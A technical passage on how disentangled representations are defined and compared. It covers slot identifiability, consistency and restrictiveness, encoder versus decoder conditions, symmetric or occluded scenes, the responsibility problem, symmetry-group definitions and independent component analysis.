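Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, combine all these requirements in one definition. Their data are scenes with K objects, and M numbers describe each object, so three objects with four properties each give 12 latents. An encoder *slot-identifies* the objects if every true slot k has a learned slot j of its own, with zⱼ = hₖ(sₖ) in every scene. Here hₖ must be a diffeomorphism, meaning a smooth map with a smooth inverse. (Readers of the paper should note that its letters are the other way round, with f for the generator and ĝ for the encoder.)

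All four codes in the table fail. The constant code is not invertible, and the rotation and the duplicate mix factors. The redundancy code fails because no diffeomorphism turns one number into two. The choice of axes within a slot is still free, as it is under Definition 2.

Slot identifiability is stricter than modularity and explicitness together. For example, if a slot stores the cube of a coordinate that can be zero, we can recover the coordinate by taking the cube root, but this inverse is not smooth because the cube root has infinite slope at zero. This probably matters more for proofs than for anyone using the code. A more practical difference is that each hₖ reaches every possible value of its slot. Since Brady and colleagues let the slots take all combinations of values, every code corresponds to some scene. However, their definition relies on a strong assumption about the data,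 since it applies only when the generator is itself a diffeomorphism.

### Consistency and restrictiveness

Shu and colleagues write their two conditions on a latent as formulas, which show more exactly how the encoder and decoder versions correspond. A model in their framework has an encoder, a decoder and a probability distribution over latents. They also assume an oracle encoder, f, which returns the true factors of any image.

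Let I be a set of slots, such as {1}, and let ∖I be all the others. To test the decoder for *consistency*, we draw the slots z_I once. We then draw the remaining slots twice, independently, from their distribution given z_I, and decode both codes. Consistency, C(I), means that the factors in I agree:

E‖ f_I(ĝ(z_I, z_∖I)) − f_I(ĝ(z_I, z′_∖I)) ‖² = 0

The E stands for the average over draws. A squared difference is never negative, so the average can be zero only if the difference is zero with probability one. For *restrictiveness*, R(I), we draw the other slots once and z_I twice, and the factors outside I must agree:

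E‖ f_∖I(ĝ(z_I, z_∖I)) − f_∖I(ĝ(z′_I, z_∖I)) ‖² = 0

The slots in I disentangle the factors in I if both equations hold.

The encoder versions exchange the roles of factors and latents. We draw true factors, generate images with g, and compare the codes. Encoder consistency is

E‖ f̂_I(g(s_I, s_∖I)) − f̂_I(g(s_I, s′_∖I)) ‖² = 0

and encoder restrictiveness changes in the same way. Take the rotation from the table, and let each factor be 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The first latent is 0.6s₁ − 0.8s₂. If we keep s₁ and draw s₂ twice, the two draws differ half the time, and the latent then differs by 0.8. The average is ½ × 0.64 = 0.32, so the encoder is not consistent. For a modular encoder it would be zero. In fact encoder consistency for slot i is almost the same as Zhang and Sugiyama's condition on that slot, except that Shu and colleagues allow exceptions that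 have probability zero.

A person can check encoder consistency without knowing the value of any factor, using only pairs of images that share the factor in question, such as photographs of different people wearing the same glasses.

The definition works for correlated factors because the remaining factors are drawn *given* s_I. If large squares are usually blue, both draws for a large square will usually be blue, and an encoder that copies the size into the first slot is still consistent. The definition would fail if one factor completely determined another. In the circuit, fixing the temperature also fixes the resistance, so an encoder could write the resistance into the temperature slot and still be consistent. Shu and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the continuous factors have a joint probability density.

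In one example from the paper, a slot is consistent but not restrictive. The factor s₁ is an angle, (s₂, s₃) is a uniformly random point in a disc, and the observation is just these three numbers. The learned decoder passes z₁ on unchanged but rotates the point (z₂, z₃) by the angle z₁. For example, it sends the code (0°, 0.5, 0) to itself and (90°, 0.5, 0) to (90°, 0, 0.5). Slot 1 is consistent because z₁ alone determines the angle, but it is not restrictive because changing z₁ also moves the point. Rotation leaves the uniform distribution on the disc unchanged, so this decoder produces exactly the right distribution of observations, even if we give the learner the true angle for each one. Labels for one factor therefore cannot guarantee that its slot affects nothing else.

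If *every* slot is consistent, however, the model is fully disentangled. With three slots, for example, if z₃ changes while z₁ and z₂ stay fixed, the first two factors also stay fixed because their slots are consistent. Only the third factor can change, which is what restrictiveness for slot 3 means. The same argument works for the other slots and for the encoder version.

The corresponding rule for restrictiveness also holds but needs another assumption. To show that s₁ depends only on z₁, we change z₂ and z₃ one at a time, but the intermediate code might be one that the model never samples. Shu and colleagues assume that a chain of such steps through possible codes always exists.

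They then trained 864 models on pictures of a coloured object in a room, each with supervision aimed at the consistency or restrictiveness of particular factors. The two properties were strongly correlated across the models, although neither implies the other. Shu and colleagues attribute the correlation to the networks themselves but don't explain how it arises. They think it may have misled earlier researchers into believing that labels for a factor are enough to disentangle it. An individual model can still have one property without the other. In one that they selected from a public collection, one latent always determined the object's colour, but changing that latent also changed the type of object.

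Data can also contain variation that nobody can label or control, and Shu and colleagues treat the background image in one of their data sets this way. They relax restrictiveness here, so that changing a slot may change the background along with the slot's own factor. They leave consistency unchanged, so changes in the background must still not affect the factor.

A constant encoder satisfies all of these equations, because every difference is zero for it. Shu and colleagues exclude it by assuming that every factor is recoverable from the observation, E‖f(g(s)) − s‖² = 0, and that f̂ likewise recovers the latents from anything ĝ generates. They also require the learned model to generate images with the same distribution as the real ones. A real image g(s) is then, with probability one, also ĝ(z) for some code z. The encoder recovers z, the decoder maps z back to the same image, and the oracle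 recovers s from that image. The code therefore determines the factors. The models in their experiments were generative adversarial networks, which need not be invertible, so the assumption that f̂ recovers the latents did not strictly hold. They report that this caused no trouble in practice.

### From the encoder to the decoder

Perfect reconstruction is all we need to get from the encoder definition to the decoder definition. Suppose ĝ(f̂(x)) = x for every observation x in X, and suppose f̂∘g = h is decomposable. Then for every setting s,

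g(s) = ĝ(f̂(g(s))) = ĝ(h(s)).

So g = ĝ∘h, and the decoder is disentangled. This holds even if g is not injective and none of the maps is continuous. If reconstructions are inexact but always within some distance ε of the original image, then ĝ(h(s)) is within ε of g(s).

The implication fails without reconstruction, as the constant encoder shows. Less extreme encoders are more likely to cause trouble in practice, such as one that keeps the size and drops the colour, or one that records a person's age group instead of their age. Joshi and colleagues constructed an encoder that discarded nine of ten factors but still got a perfect score on DCI-D, a widely used measure of disentanglement.

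Explicitness does not quite replace reconstruction, because it guarantees that a good decoder exists but not that the trained decoder is good. If f̂ is explicit with readout r, then the decoder g∘r reconstructs every image, because g(r(f̂(g(s)))) = g(s). Conversely, perfect reconstruction implies explicitness when g is injective, since we can decode the code to an image and then invert g.

That last procedure, g⁻¹∘ĝ, is itself a readout, but Zhang and Sugiyama's theorem doesn't imply that ĝ handles each slot separately, because it shows only that *some* readout does. For example, the earlier decoder for the redundancy code ((s₁, s₁), s₂) sends ((a, b), c) to (a, c + a − b). The observations here are the factors themselves, so this decoder is also a readout, and it is correct on every code that the encoder produces. The readout (a, c) is correct on the same codes and handles each slot separately.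 The theorem guarantees that a readout like (a, c) exists, but the trained decoder may be the other one. If f̂∘g is surjective, there is only one readout, so it must be the one that works slot by slot.

### From the decoder to the encoder

For the converse, suppose the decoder is disentangled, so that g = ĝ∘h with h decomposable, and suppose again that reconstruction is perfect. For every setting s we then have

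ĝ(f̂(g(s))) = g(s) = ĝ(h(s)).

The codes f̂(g(s)) and h(s) decode to the same image. If ĝ is injective, only one code decodes to each image, so f̂∘g = h and the encoder is disentangled too.

If ĝ is not injective, several codes can produce the same image, and the encoder may output codes that mix the factors. In the earlier example with the flawless traversals, the encoder outputs ((s₁, s₂), s₂), so it fails. The decoder ignores the second number in the first slot, so it passes with the decomposable map h(s) = ((s₁, 0), s₂).

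We could also make the two definitions agree by restricting the codes. With perfect reconstruction, ĝ is injective on the set f̂(X) of codes that the encoder produces, because each of these codes decodes to the image it came from, and that image has only one code. If we take f̂(X) as the code space Z, h must take its values there, and the proof above goes through. This rules out the map ((s₁, 0), s₂), since the encoder outputs a zero in that position only when the colour is zero. So under perfect reconstruction the definitions can disagree only when the decoder definition allows codes that the encoder never produces. The encoder definition is better for someone who only encodes images and reads factors from the result, because those extra codes are irrelevant to them, but someone who enters codes by hand may well want them.

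The converse is also more fragile than the implication from encoder to decoder. Suppose the decoder is exactly disentangled, reconstructions are off by up to ε, and moving a code by a distance d always changes the image by at least cd. Then f̂(g(s)) can differ from h(s) by as much as ε/c. If c is 0.01, a reconstruction error of 0.005 allows the code to be off by 0.5, which could be half the range of a latent. So if a decoder hardly responds to one of its latents, the encoder may put traces of other factors into that latent while the decoder remains nearly perfect by every test on images.

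The converse requires only ĝ to be injective, not g. But if g sends two settings to the same image, a learned decoder identical to g does too, so the proof doesn't apply to it, even though that decoder is still disentangled.

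## What happens when different factor values produce the same observation?

An encoder receives only the image, so if two settings s and s′ of the source factors produce the same image, it must give them the same code. If f̂∘g is also decomposable, each slot of the code depends on a single factor, so the slot for factor i must have the same value at sᵢ as at s′ᵢ, whatever the other factors are. A single pair of settings that produce the same image therefore prevents the encoder from distinguishing sᵢ from s′ᵢ in any image.

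When the square shrinks to size zero, every colour gives the same black image, so the colour slot must have the same value for every colour. Because the slot depends on colour alone, this also holds for larger squares. An encoder that satisfies f̂∘g = h at all sizes therefore cannot encode colour, even when the square fills half the frame.

The decoder condition avoids this problem because the map h in g = ĝ∘h takes factors, not images, as input. It can therefore map two factor settings to different codes even if they produce the same image. The true generator still satisfies the condition when used as the decoder, which shows that a suitable decoder exists but not that training will find one.

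How much an encoder loses depends on which factor settings produce the same image. Matthes and colleagues divide non-invertible generators into two groups. In the first, every small change of the factors still changes the image, and only settings some distance apart give the same one. Their examples are a joint angle that repeats every full turn and a pair of identical balls. In the second group, whole regions of settings give the same image, as when one object hides another. Although the joint angle and the identical balls both belong to the first group, the joint angle is a much milder problem for an encoder.

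### A joint that turns more than once

For images of a robot arm with one rotary joint, the factors could be the joint's angle θ, counted over several turns, and the arm's colour. The angles θ and θ + 360° put the arm in the same position, so the angle slot must have the same value at both. Many useful functions meet this requirement, such as the remainder after dividing θ by 360. The encoder loses the number of completed turns, but no image shows that number, so the encoder can be decomposable and still keep all the visible information.

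The difficulty is continuity. As the arm passes its starting position, the remainder drops from just under 360 to 0, although the image hardly changes. No other one-number code does better. Suppose u(θ) is continuous and repeats every 360°, and let

d(θ) = u(θ + 180°) − u(θ)

be the difference between the codes of two opposite positions. Half a turn later the two positions have changed places, so d(θ + 180°) = −d(θ). A continuous function that goes from some value to its negative must pass through zero on the way, and where d is zero, two opposite positions share a code. A one-number slot must therefore either jump or confuse the arm with its opposite.

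A slot that holds the pair (cos θ, sin θ) varies continuously with the angle θ and gives every position its own code. The map is decomposable because both numbers depend only on the angle.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks*, recommend this pair for rotations in the plane and show that a continuous representation of rotations in three dimensions needs at least five numbers. In their autoencoder tests, discontinuous representations had mean errors up to 14 times those of continuous ones, and errors above 170 degrees at some rotations even after training converged.

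Those large errors arise because standard networks are continuous and cannot jump. In *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding*, Batson, Haaf and colleagues (2021) trained autoencoders with a single latent on points of a circle. Some part of the circle is always reconstructed badly, although one number is enough to specify a point on it. Suppose the encoder gives the arm the code 359 at 359° and the code 1 at 1°. In the two degrees between these positions, a continuous encoder must pass through every number from 359 down to 1, including 180. An arm that points almost exactly in its starting direction therefore gets the code for the opposite direction. Training can shrink the range of angles where this happens but cannot remove it.

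The readout from cosine and sine back to an angle cannot be continuous everywhere, and *Topological Constraints on Homeomorphic Auto-Encoding* (2018) proves that the same is true of an encoder that must return a point on the circle for every conceivable input. The encoder's discontinuity matters little if the only inputs are images of the arm.

A decoder can take the angle θ as a plain number and draw the arm continuously, with the same position at 0°, 360° and 720°. It can also take the cosine and sine of θ. Both decoders satisfy the definition, with h(θ) = θ for the first and h(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ) for the second. An autoencoder with the first decoder still needs a discontinuous encoder, so it will still reconstruct some images poorly.

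### When the repetition depends on another factor

So far the angle has repeated in the same way for arms of every colour, but with shapes the repetition can differ. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, an oval after half a turn and a heart only after a full turn. The images of Higgins and colleagues contain all three, with shape and rotation as separate factors. Because of the squares, the rotation slot must have the same value at θ and θ + 90°. The slot cannot depend on shape, so this also holds for hearts. A decomposable encoder for these images must give an upright heart the same code as that heart lying on its side. If we added a disc to the shapes, the rotation slot would have to be constant.

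Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021), in *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators*, make a similar argument with three-pixel images. The transformation shifts the pixels sideways, with the last pixel wrapping round to the front. Most images have three shifted versions, which a disentangled code should label in the same way for every image. The all-black image looks the same after every shift, so its single version would need three labels at once. They then prove that, for any finite group of transformations such as these shifts, no continuous encoder can give the transformation its own part of the code when the data include every possible image.

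Leaving out the duplicate settings avoids the problem when shapes are distinct, but not when they can vary gradually. If squares rotate only from 0° up to 90° and ovals only up to 180°, each image has one setting and an encoder can return it. To show what happens with gradual variation, Bouchacourt and colleagues take an equilateral triangle and alter one corner very slightly. The altered triangle has no symmetry, so it needs different rotation codes at 0° and 120°, yet the two images are almost identical. An encoder that keeps shape and rotation apart must therefore be discontinuous around every symmetric image.

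They also trained a variational autoencoder and two variants on handwritten digits, each rotated to ten angles. When all the digits were fours, varying one latent approximately rotated the digit. With all ten digits, the effect of rotation was spread over many latents. They then supervised an autoencoder by giving it the rotation between pairs of images and confining the rotation's effect to two latents. This worked for some digits and failed for others. On 2,000 simple shapes in all orientations, the model often produced a different, stereotyped shape.

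These failures may have several causes, and the experiments do not isolate the effect of symmetry. Bouchacourt and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model with more training might do better, since their theorem rules out only perfect disentanglement. Their solution lets a rotation change the whole code in a prescribed way, so each factor no longer has its own slot. The decoder definition can keep one slot per factor, because a decoder that takes a shape and an angle can draw the same image for a square at four different angles.

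### Two identical balls

Let the factors be the positions p and q of two balls that look the same and never overlap. Swapping the balls leaves the image unchanged, so g(p, q) = g(q, p). Suppose some encoder f̂ satisfies f̂∘g = h with h decomposable. Then one slot depends only on the first ball's position and the other only on the second's, so h(p, q) = (a(p), b(q)), up to the order of the slots.

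1. The settings (p, q) and (q, p) give the same image and so the same code. Hence a(p) = a(q) and b(p) = b(q) whenever p and q are far enough apart for both balls to fit.
2. If two positions p and p′ are too close for that, choose a third position r well away from both. By step 1, a(p) = a(r) = a(p′), and likewise for b.
3. So a has the same value everywhere, and so does b.

The encoder must therefore give every image the same code. The proof assumes only that the frame has room for the third position, so neither a discontinuous encoder nor a larger slot helps. With identical objects, an encoder cannot satisfy the definition and also allow perfect reconstruction. Colour makes no difference if either ball can have any colour, because we can exchange the colours along with the positions.

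The true generator, used as a decoder, satisfies the definition with either h(p, q) = (p, q) or h(p, q) = (q, p), because it draws one ball at the position given in each slot, and swapping the positions produces the same image. The definition therefore doesn't require deciding which ball in an image is the first.

An encoder needs some rule for this. Mansouri, Hartford and colleagues (2023) point out in *Object-centric architectures enable efficient causal representation learning* that most theories of how to recover an image's factors avoid the problem by assuming an injective generator. One simple rule, which loses nothing visible, is to put the left ball in slot 1 and the right ball in slot 2. If the first ball is on the left, f̂∘g returns (p, q), and if it is on the right, f̂∘g returns (q, p). Each of these maps is decomposable, but they assign the factors to slots differently, so f̂∘g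 as a whole is not. The table shows what happens when one ball passes above the other.

| Moving ball | Resting ball | Slot 1 (left ball) | Slot 2 (right ball) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, 1) | (0, 0) | (−0.1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (0.1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.1, 1) |

One ball has moved by 0.2, and both slots have changed by about 1. However short we make the move across the middle, the slots still change by that much.

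### The responsibility problem

A different rule would put the jump somewhere else, but every rule that assigns one ball to each slot has a jump. Suppose the balls are fixed to the ends of a stick that turns about its midpoint. After half a turn, the balls have changed places and the image is the same as at the start, so the encoder must return the same code. But if slot 1 had held the same ball's position throughout, it would now hold the other ball's starting position. Slot 1 must therefore have switched balls at some angle, making its value jump by the length of the stick, and slot 2 must have switched at the same angle.

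Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2019), in *FSPool*, call this the responsibility problem, because each output of a network is responsible for one element of an unordered set. Their main example is the four corners of a square. A quarter turn moves each corner to the position of the next, so at some angle during the turn all four outputs must change at once.

They tested this with regular polygons that differed only in rotation. Their autoencoders compress a set of corners into a code and then output a list of corners, so the network that outputs the list faces the same choice as the image encoder here. With two corners, an ordinary output network had an error of about 0.008, compared with 0.36 for guessing the rotation at random. With 16 or more corners, it did no better than guessing, because it produced the same points for every input. As the number of corners grows, the outputs have to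 change places more often within a full turn.

The FSPool method brought the error close to zero for every polygon from 2 to 64 corners. It sorts the features of the corners, stores the permutation, and reverses it at the output, so the list comes out in its original order. This cannot work for an image encoder, because the picture of the stick is identical after half a turn and contains no order to restore.

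Hayes, Saitis and Fazekas (2023) prove in *The Responsibility Problem in Neural Networks with Unordered Targets* that in two or more dimensions every such assignment is discontinuous at uncountably many sets. Their proof treats assignments that follow a fixed sorting order separately from those that do not. The turning stick gives a shorter argument. Sticks of different lengths never produce the same pair of positions, so each length needs its own jump, and there are uncountably many lengths.

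On a line, by contrast, an encoder can avoid a jump. Two beads on a straight wire cannot pass each other, so an encoder that always lists the left bead first is continuous. If either bead may be the first factor, the earlier proof still applies, and this encoder is not decomposable even though it is continuous.

Jumps do most harm to methods that learn from pairs of images. Mansouri and colleagues tested a method that takes images from before and after a known change to one coordinate of one object, and trains the code to shift by the same amount. The training signal is wrong if the slots exchange their contents between the two images. The method recovered the latents almost perfectly when the balls could be told apart by colour. With k randomly coloured balls, the average correlation between learned and true latents was at most 1/k. We would expect a correlation of 1/k if each learned latent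 followed the right ball one time in k and an unrelated ball the rest of the time.

Mansouri and colleagues then treated the latents as an unordered set. Their encoder divides the pixels among the objects, applies the same network to each part, and matches the objects before the change to those after it. This restored performance. The method also needs only one kth as many different changes during training, since what the network learns from one ball applies to all. A set is probably the more natural description of such images, but both definitions of disentanglement presuppose fixed slots, which a set lacks.

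### A ball hidden behind another

As an example of occlusion, suppose a small ball with radius r and centre q passes behind a large ball with radius R and centre p. The small ball is hidden when the distance between p and q is less than ρ = R − r. For a fixed p, all these values of q give the same image. Matthes and colleagues call the set of all such pairs (p, q) a hyper-tube, because it contains a disc of small-ball positions for every position of the large ball.

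Suppose again that f̂∘g is decomposable, with h(p, q) = (a(p), b(q)). The image doesn't change while q moves within the disc of radius ρ around p, so b must be constant on that disc. Matthes and colleagues allow both balls to be anywhere in the plane, so b is constant on *every* disc of radius ρ. We can connect any two positions of the small ball by a chain of overlapping discs, and b has the same value on discs that overlap, so b is constant on the whole plane.

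For example, if R is 1.5 and r is 0.5, the discs have radius 1. Three of them, centred at 0.9, 2.5 and 4.1 on the horizontal axis, connect position 0 to position 5. The first two overlap from 1.5 to 1.9, and the last two from 3.1 to 3.5.

So b is constant everywhere, and the encoder's output contains no information about the small ball, even for images where that ball is fully visible. The output can still give the large ball's position exactly. The argument is similar to the one for the colour of the vanishing square, but here we need the chain because no single position of the large ball hides every position of the small one, whereas a single size of the square hid all the colours at once.

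An encoder that outputs the small ball's position whenever the ball is visible violates the definition, and it must also be discontinuous. If the small ball slides behind the large one from the left, the image approaches the picture of the large ball alone, while the correct code for the small ball approaches a point at distance ρ to the left of p. If it slides in from the right, the image approaches the same picture, but the code approaches a point at distance ρ to the right of p, and no code for that picture can be close to both points.

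The true generator also qualifies as a decoder here. It draws the large ball over the small one, so the small ball's slot sometimes has no effect on the image, which Definition 2 allows.

### Is disentanglement undecidable behind the large ball?

Matthes and colleagues are more cautious about this case. They conclude that a suitably constrained decoder must be disentangled outside the hyper-tube, but they call disentanglement "undecidable" inside it. This is because if the large ball moves slightly while hiding the small one, the image does not show whether the small ball has moved too.

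This is true, but it concerns what we can infer from an image, while Definition 2 requires only that a suitable h exist. For a given g and ĝ, such an h either exists or doesn't, and the hidden settings help determine which.

Every position of the small ball is visible for some position of the large one. So if the decoder can produce each visible scene from only one code, these scenes determine a(p) and b(q) for all positions, and therefore h. Since h is decomposable, it must use the same values when the small ball is hidden. We then only need to check whether ĝ(a(p), b(q)) shows the large ball alone, in the right place, whenever the small ball is hidden. Anyone with the decoder and the two functions can do this by setting the slots by hand.

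An autoencoder that reconstructs every image perfectly may or may not have a disentangled decoder. Suppose there are two decoders, each with one slot for p and one for q. The first is g itself. The second agrees with g whenever the small ball is visible, but when the small ball is hidden it draws the large ball slightly displaced towards the hidden centre. The displacement is zero when the centres coincide and fades to zero at the edge of the hidden region. Both decoders are paired with an encoder that outputs both positions when both balls are visible and writes p into both slots when only the large one is. Both autoencoders reconstruct every image perfectly, because the encoder represents a hidden ball only by the code (p, p), where the displacement is zero. Only the first decoder is disentangled, because changing the small-ball slot in the second can move the large ball.

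Perfect reconstruction therefore does not distinguish the two decoders. Matthes and colleagues are right in that sense, but "not determined by the data" would be a better description than "undecidable".

Their conclusion about the region outside the hyper-tube also needs some care, because it reuses the argument for balls that never overlap. That argument rests on conditions about how the factors affect the pixels, and the paper says elsewhere that partial occlusion generally violates at least two of them. A ring of positions where the large ball covers part of the small one always surrounds the hidden region. In a table comparing such theories, *Beyond ICA* (2026) lists the framework as covering non-injective generators only where they are locally injective. The joint and the identical balls meet that requirement, but the hidden ball does not.

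### The two-ball experiment

Matthes and colleagues tested the case of identical balls on a trained model. Each 64 by 64 pixel colour image shows two balls. Each ball has a horizontal position, a vertical position and a colour between green and red, so six numbers determine an image. Either ball can have any colour, so colour doesn't identify which ball is first. The researchers drew the factors uniformly but removed images with occlusion, which makes the positions slightly dependent on each other. The data set has 300,000 images for training, 10,000 for validation and 50,000 for testing.

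The encoder is a ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, followed by three layers that reduce its output to two slots of three numbers each. The decoder is additive:

ĝ(z) = ĝ⁽¹⁾(z₁) + ĝ⁽²⁾(z₂)

Each term is a separate network that turns one slot into a full image, and the two networks share no weights. Nothing in the training favoured disentanglement apart from this restriction on the decoder. The only objective was to reduce the mean squared reconstruction error, over 1,000 passes through the training images. Matthes and colleagues repeated the run with five random seeds.

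The root-mean-square error was 1.30 ± 0.18 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Images drawn from a single slot come out too bright. This is harmless, because we can add a constant to one term and subtract it from the other without changing the sum.

Measuring disentanglement was harder. The slot identifiability score (SIS) measures how well each true factor can be predicted from its own slot and not from the others, but the data set may list the same two balls in either order, so the prediction has no unique target. Matthes and colleagues therefore restrict the settings to a *fundamental domain*, a connected set that contains every pair of balls in exactly one order. Always listing the left ball first defines such a set, apart from ties. The generator is invertible on a fundamental domain, so each image has one correct target.

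There are infinitely many fundamental domains, and a poor choice would make the score misleading. Suppose the encoder puts the upper ball in slot 1, but we test it against factors that list the left ball first. Whenever the upper ball is on the right, slot 1 holds the ball that the factors list second, so the score falls even though each slot encodes only one ball. A predictor with access to the whole code could correct for this, but it would have to learn a discontinuous function.

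Matthes and colleagues avoid this by choosing the order of the true factors separately for each reconstructed image. They find the centres of mass of the two balls in the reconstruction and use the order that best matches them. The score on these reordered factors, which they call SIS*, was almost perfect at 99.6 ± 0.05 over the five seeds.

The reordering in SIS* removes any penalty for exchanging the balls, so an encoder that exchanged them in every second image could score as well as one that rarely did. This is reasonable for testing whether each slot describes a single ball, but the score doesn't measure how often the encoder jumps. The experiment also has no comparison model with an ordinary decoder, so we can't tell from it how much the additive form contributed.

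To look for jumps, the researchers varied one true factor at a time and plotted all six learned latents. Changes to the first ball affected only slot 2, and changes to the second affected only slot 1, except that the latents jumped about halfway through the second ball's horizontal movement. On either side of the jump, only one slot responded to the movement.

The reconstructions from the same sequence match the originals throughout and show no sign of the jump. We should expect this if the slots exchange balls and each half of the decoder can draw a ball of any colour at any position, because the codes just before and just after the exchange then decode to nearly the same image. However, someone who tracks the second ball by reading slot 1 would suddenly be following the first.

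The encoder is a continuous network, so the apparent jump must be a very steep change. While the slots exchange balls, the code passes through intermediate values, and some images with those values must come out wrong, as some positions of the robot arm did. Presumably these images are so rare that the sequence did not include them and they hardly affect the average error.

Matthes and colleagues note that such a discontinuity can trap training in a poor solution, although it caused no trouble here. *Topological Obstructions and How to Avoid Them* (2023) describes similar traps for encoders whose latent space has a prescribed geometric shape. Some random starting points led to codes connected in the wrong way. Escape depended on the random jumps produced by a large enough learning rate, and it could take many passes through the data. The two-ball model may have had an easier task because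 its decoder works with the balls in either order, so the encoder could place the discontinuity wherever it did least damage.

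## How do definitions based on symmetry or statistical independence differ?

The definitions so far take a list of source factors as given and test whether a model keeps them separate. Someone has to supply that list, and for photographs it isn't obvious what should be on it. Other definitions derive the factors from something else, such as the ways a scene can change or how often each scene occurs, and these approaches don't always give the same factors.

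### Splitting a group of transformations

In 2018, Higgins and colleagues replaced the list of factors with a *group* of transformations. Performing any two transformations in a group in succession gives another member, each transformation has an inverse, and doing nothing counts as a member. Their example is a grid with one object that can move horizontally or vertically, or change colour around a wheel of hues. An object that leaves the grid at one edge returns at the opposite one. The group splits into subgroups of horizontal shifts, vertical shifts and colour changes. Transformations from different subgroups give the same result in either order.

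An encoder is disentangled with respect to this split if it meets three conditions:

1. Every transformation γ of the scene has a counterpart that acts on codes.
2. Transforming the scene and then encoding it gives the same code as encoding it and then applying the counterpart, so f̂(g(γ·s)) = γ·f̂(g(s)).
3. The code divides into slots, and each subgroup changes only its own slot.

A slot can hold several numbers, along any axes.

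The symmetry-based definition is close to the encoder definition. Suppose each subgroup changes one source factor, leaves the others alone, and can take its factor from any value to any other. Let s and s′ be two settings of the factors with the same value of factor i. The other subgroups can turn s into s′ by changing the remaining factors one at a time. None of these transformations affects slot i, so slot i is the same for s and s′. Slot i therefore depends on factor i alone, and f̂∘g is decomposable.

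Conversely, suppose f̂∘g is decomposable and injective, and every combination of factors occurs. Slot i then holds mᵢ(sᵢ) for some injective function mᵢ. To apply a transformation γ to this slot, we recover the factor, transform it and encode it again, which sends mᵢ(sᵢ) to mᵢ(γ·sᵢ). We can leave slot values that no scene produces unchanged. This gives an action on codes that meets all three conditions.

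Without injectivity, the converse can fail. Suppose a slot records only whether the object is in the left or right half of a grid with four columns. A step right from the first column keeps the object in the left half, but a step right from the second moves it into the right half. Both columns have the same code, so no single operation on codes can match the step. A constant encoder still passes, because the operation matching each step can leave the code unchanged. Higgins and colleagues agree that a disentangled representation should capture all the factors, but their three conditions don't require it.

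Since the conditions concern f̂∘g, they have the same problem as the encoder definition when different factor settings produce the same image. Higgins and colleagues mention occlusion and suggest that an agent can move to see what is hidden, but that doesn't help with a fixed collection of images.

The split also has to be specified, because the group alone doesn't determine it. Let x be the object's column and c its hue, with N columns and N hues. One subgroup could move the object right, while another moves it right and advances its hue. Together they still produce every combination of shift and colour change, and the order in which they are applied doesn't matter. With respect to this split, the code (x − c, c) is disentangled, because the first subgroup changes only x − c and the second changes only c.

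A split can also be finer than we want. On a ring of six columns, a shift by three changes whether the column number is odd or even but not its remainder on division by 3, and a shift by four does the reverse, so horizontal position counts as two factors. Higgins and colleagues suggest a ring of four as an example, but its shifts don't split this way. They assume that the world has a natural split and leave finding it to later work, perhaps with agents that learn by acting.

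They also define a stricter, *linear* version, in which each transformation multiplies the code by a matrix. Storing the cosine and sine of the object's position around each ring achieves this. With eight columns, one step right rotates the first pair of numbers by 45 degrees. A variational autoencoder they trained on the grid learned a simpler code, with three latents roughly proportional to x, y and c. A step right added a constant to one latent, and the code did not represent the grid's wraparound.

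### Rotations in three dimensions

Rotations about three perpendicular axes don't split the orientation of a solid object into separate factors, because the order of the rotations affects the result. If an arrow points straight up, a 90-degree turn about the east–west axis can make it point south. A 90-degree turn about the north–south axis then leaves it pointing south. If we make the same two turns in the opposite order, the first makes the arrow point east and the second leaves it pointing east.

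If each turn changed only its own slot, making the turns in either order would give the same code, even though the arrow ends up pointing in different directions. A code that keeps the orientation therefore can't have one slot per axis. Higgins and colleagues conclude that the whole orientation belongs in one slot, which can still be separate from a slot for colour.

Definition 2, the decoder condition g = ĝ∘h, allows three one-dimensional factors here. If the source factors are the heading, pitch and roll that describe an aircraft's orientation, a decoder with one slot for each can satisfy the definition. The axis about which the aircraft pitches depends on its heading, so these are not rotations about three fixed axes. The two definitions disagree in this case about what can count as a factor.

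### Letting each subgroup change the whole code

Bouchacourt and colleagues drop the third condition to avoid the discontinuous encoders described earlier. Each subgroup has its own operators on codes, and an operator may change every latent. The encoder must still satisfy the second condition. The subgroups need not commute, as long as every transformation is a product of one member from each and any two subgroups share only the transformation that does nothing.

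For the three-pixel images that shift sideways, the pixels can serve as the code. A shift takes (5, 2, 0) to (0, 5, 2), and the operator on codes does the same. The black image causes no difficulty, since (0, 0, 0) shifts to itself.

Bouchacourt and colleagues prove that a linear encoder, combined with an operator that shifts entries of the code, is enough for finite cycles of this kind. In their experiments, such a model learned to rotate simple shapes but failed when they confined the rotation to two latents. A version with several operators in sequence handled five horizontal and five vertical shifts combined with four rotations, which do not commute with the shifts. Training required pairs of images from before and after a transformation. The theory requires knowing the number of steps in each cycle and doesn't cover continuous transformations.

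However, the definition constrains the code very little unless we restrict the operators. For any injective encoder, we can build an operator that maps the code back to the image, transforms the image and encodes the result. The mixed code (s₁ + s₂, s₁ − s₂) satisfies the definition because raising s₁ by 1 adds (1, 1) to the code. Separate operators let someone rotate an object without recolouring it, but a program that needs only the object's colour may have to read the whole code.

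### Independent latents

A much older approach uses statistical independence. Latents are statistically independent when their joint density is a product, p(z) = p₁(z₁) × … × p_L(z_L), so knowing some of them doesn't help to predict the others. If size and colour vary independently in the data, a code with independent latents may recover them. This condition depends only on the distribution of the codes, so it can be stated without a list of factors or a symmetry group. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) is the attempt to recover independent sources from observed mixtures of them.

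Independence is not sufficient for disentanglement. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so a rotation leaves it unchanged. The latents

z₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and z₂ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2

are therefore independent too, although each depends on both factors. As Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain, statisticians met this problem decades ago in factor analysis.

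For linear mixtures, the problem arises only with Gaussian variables. If s₁ and s₂ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, the same rotation makes z₂ zero exactly when z₁ is nonzero, so the latents are dependent. Linear ICA can recover the sources up to order and scale if at most one of them is Gaussian.

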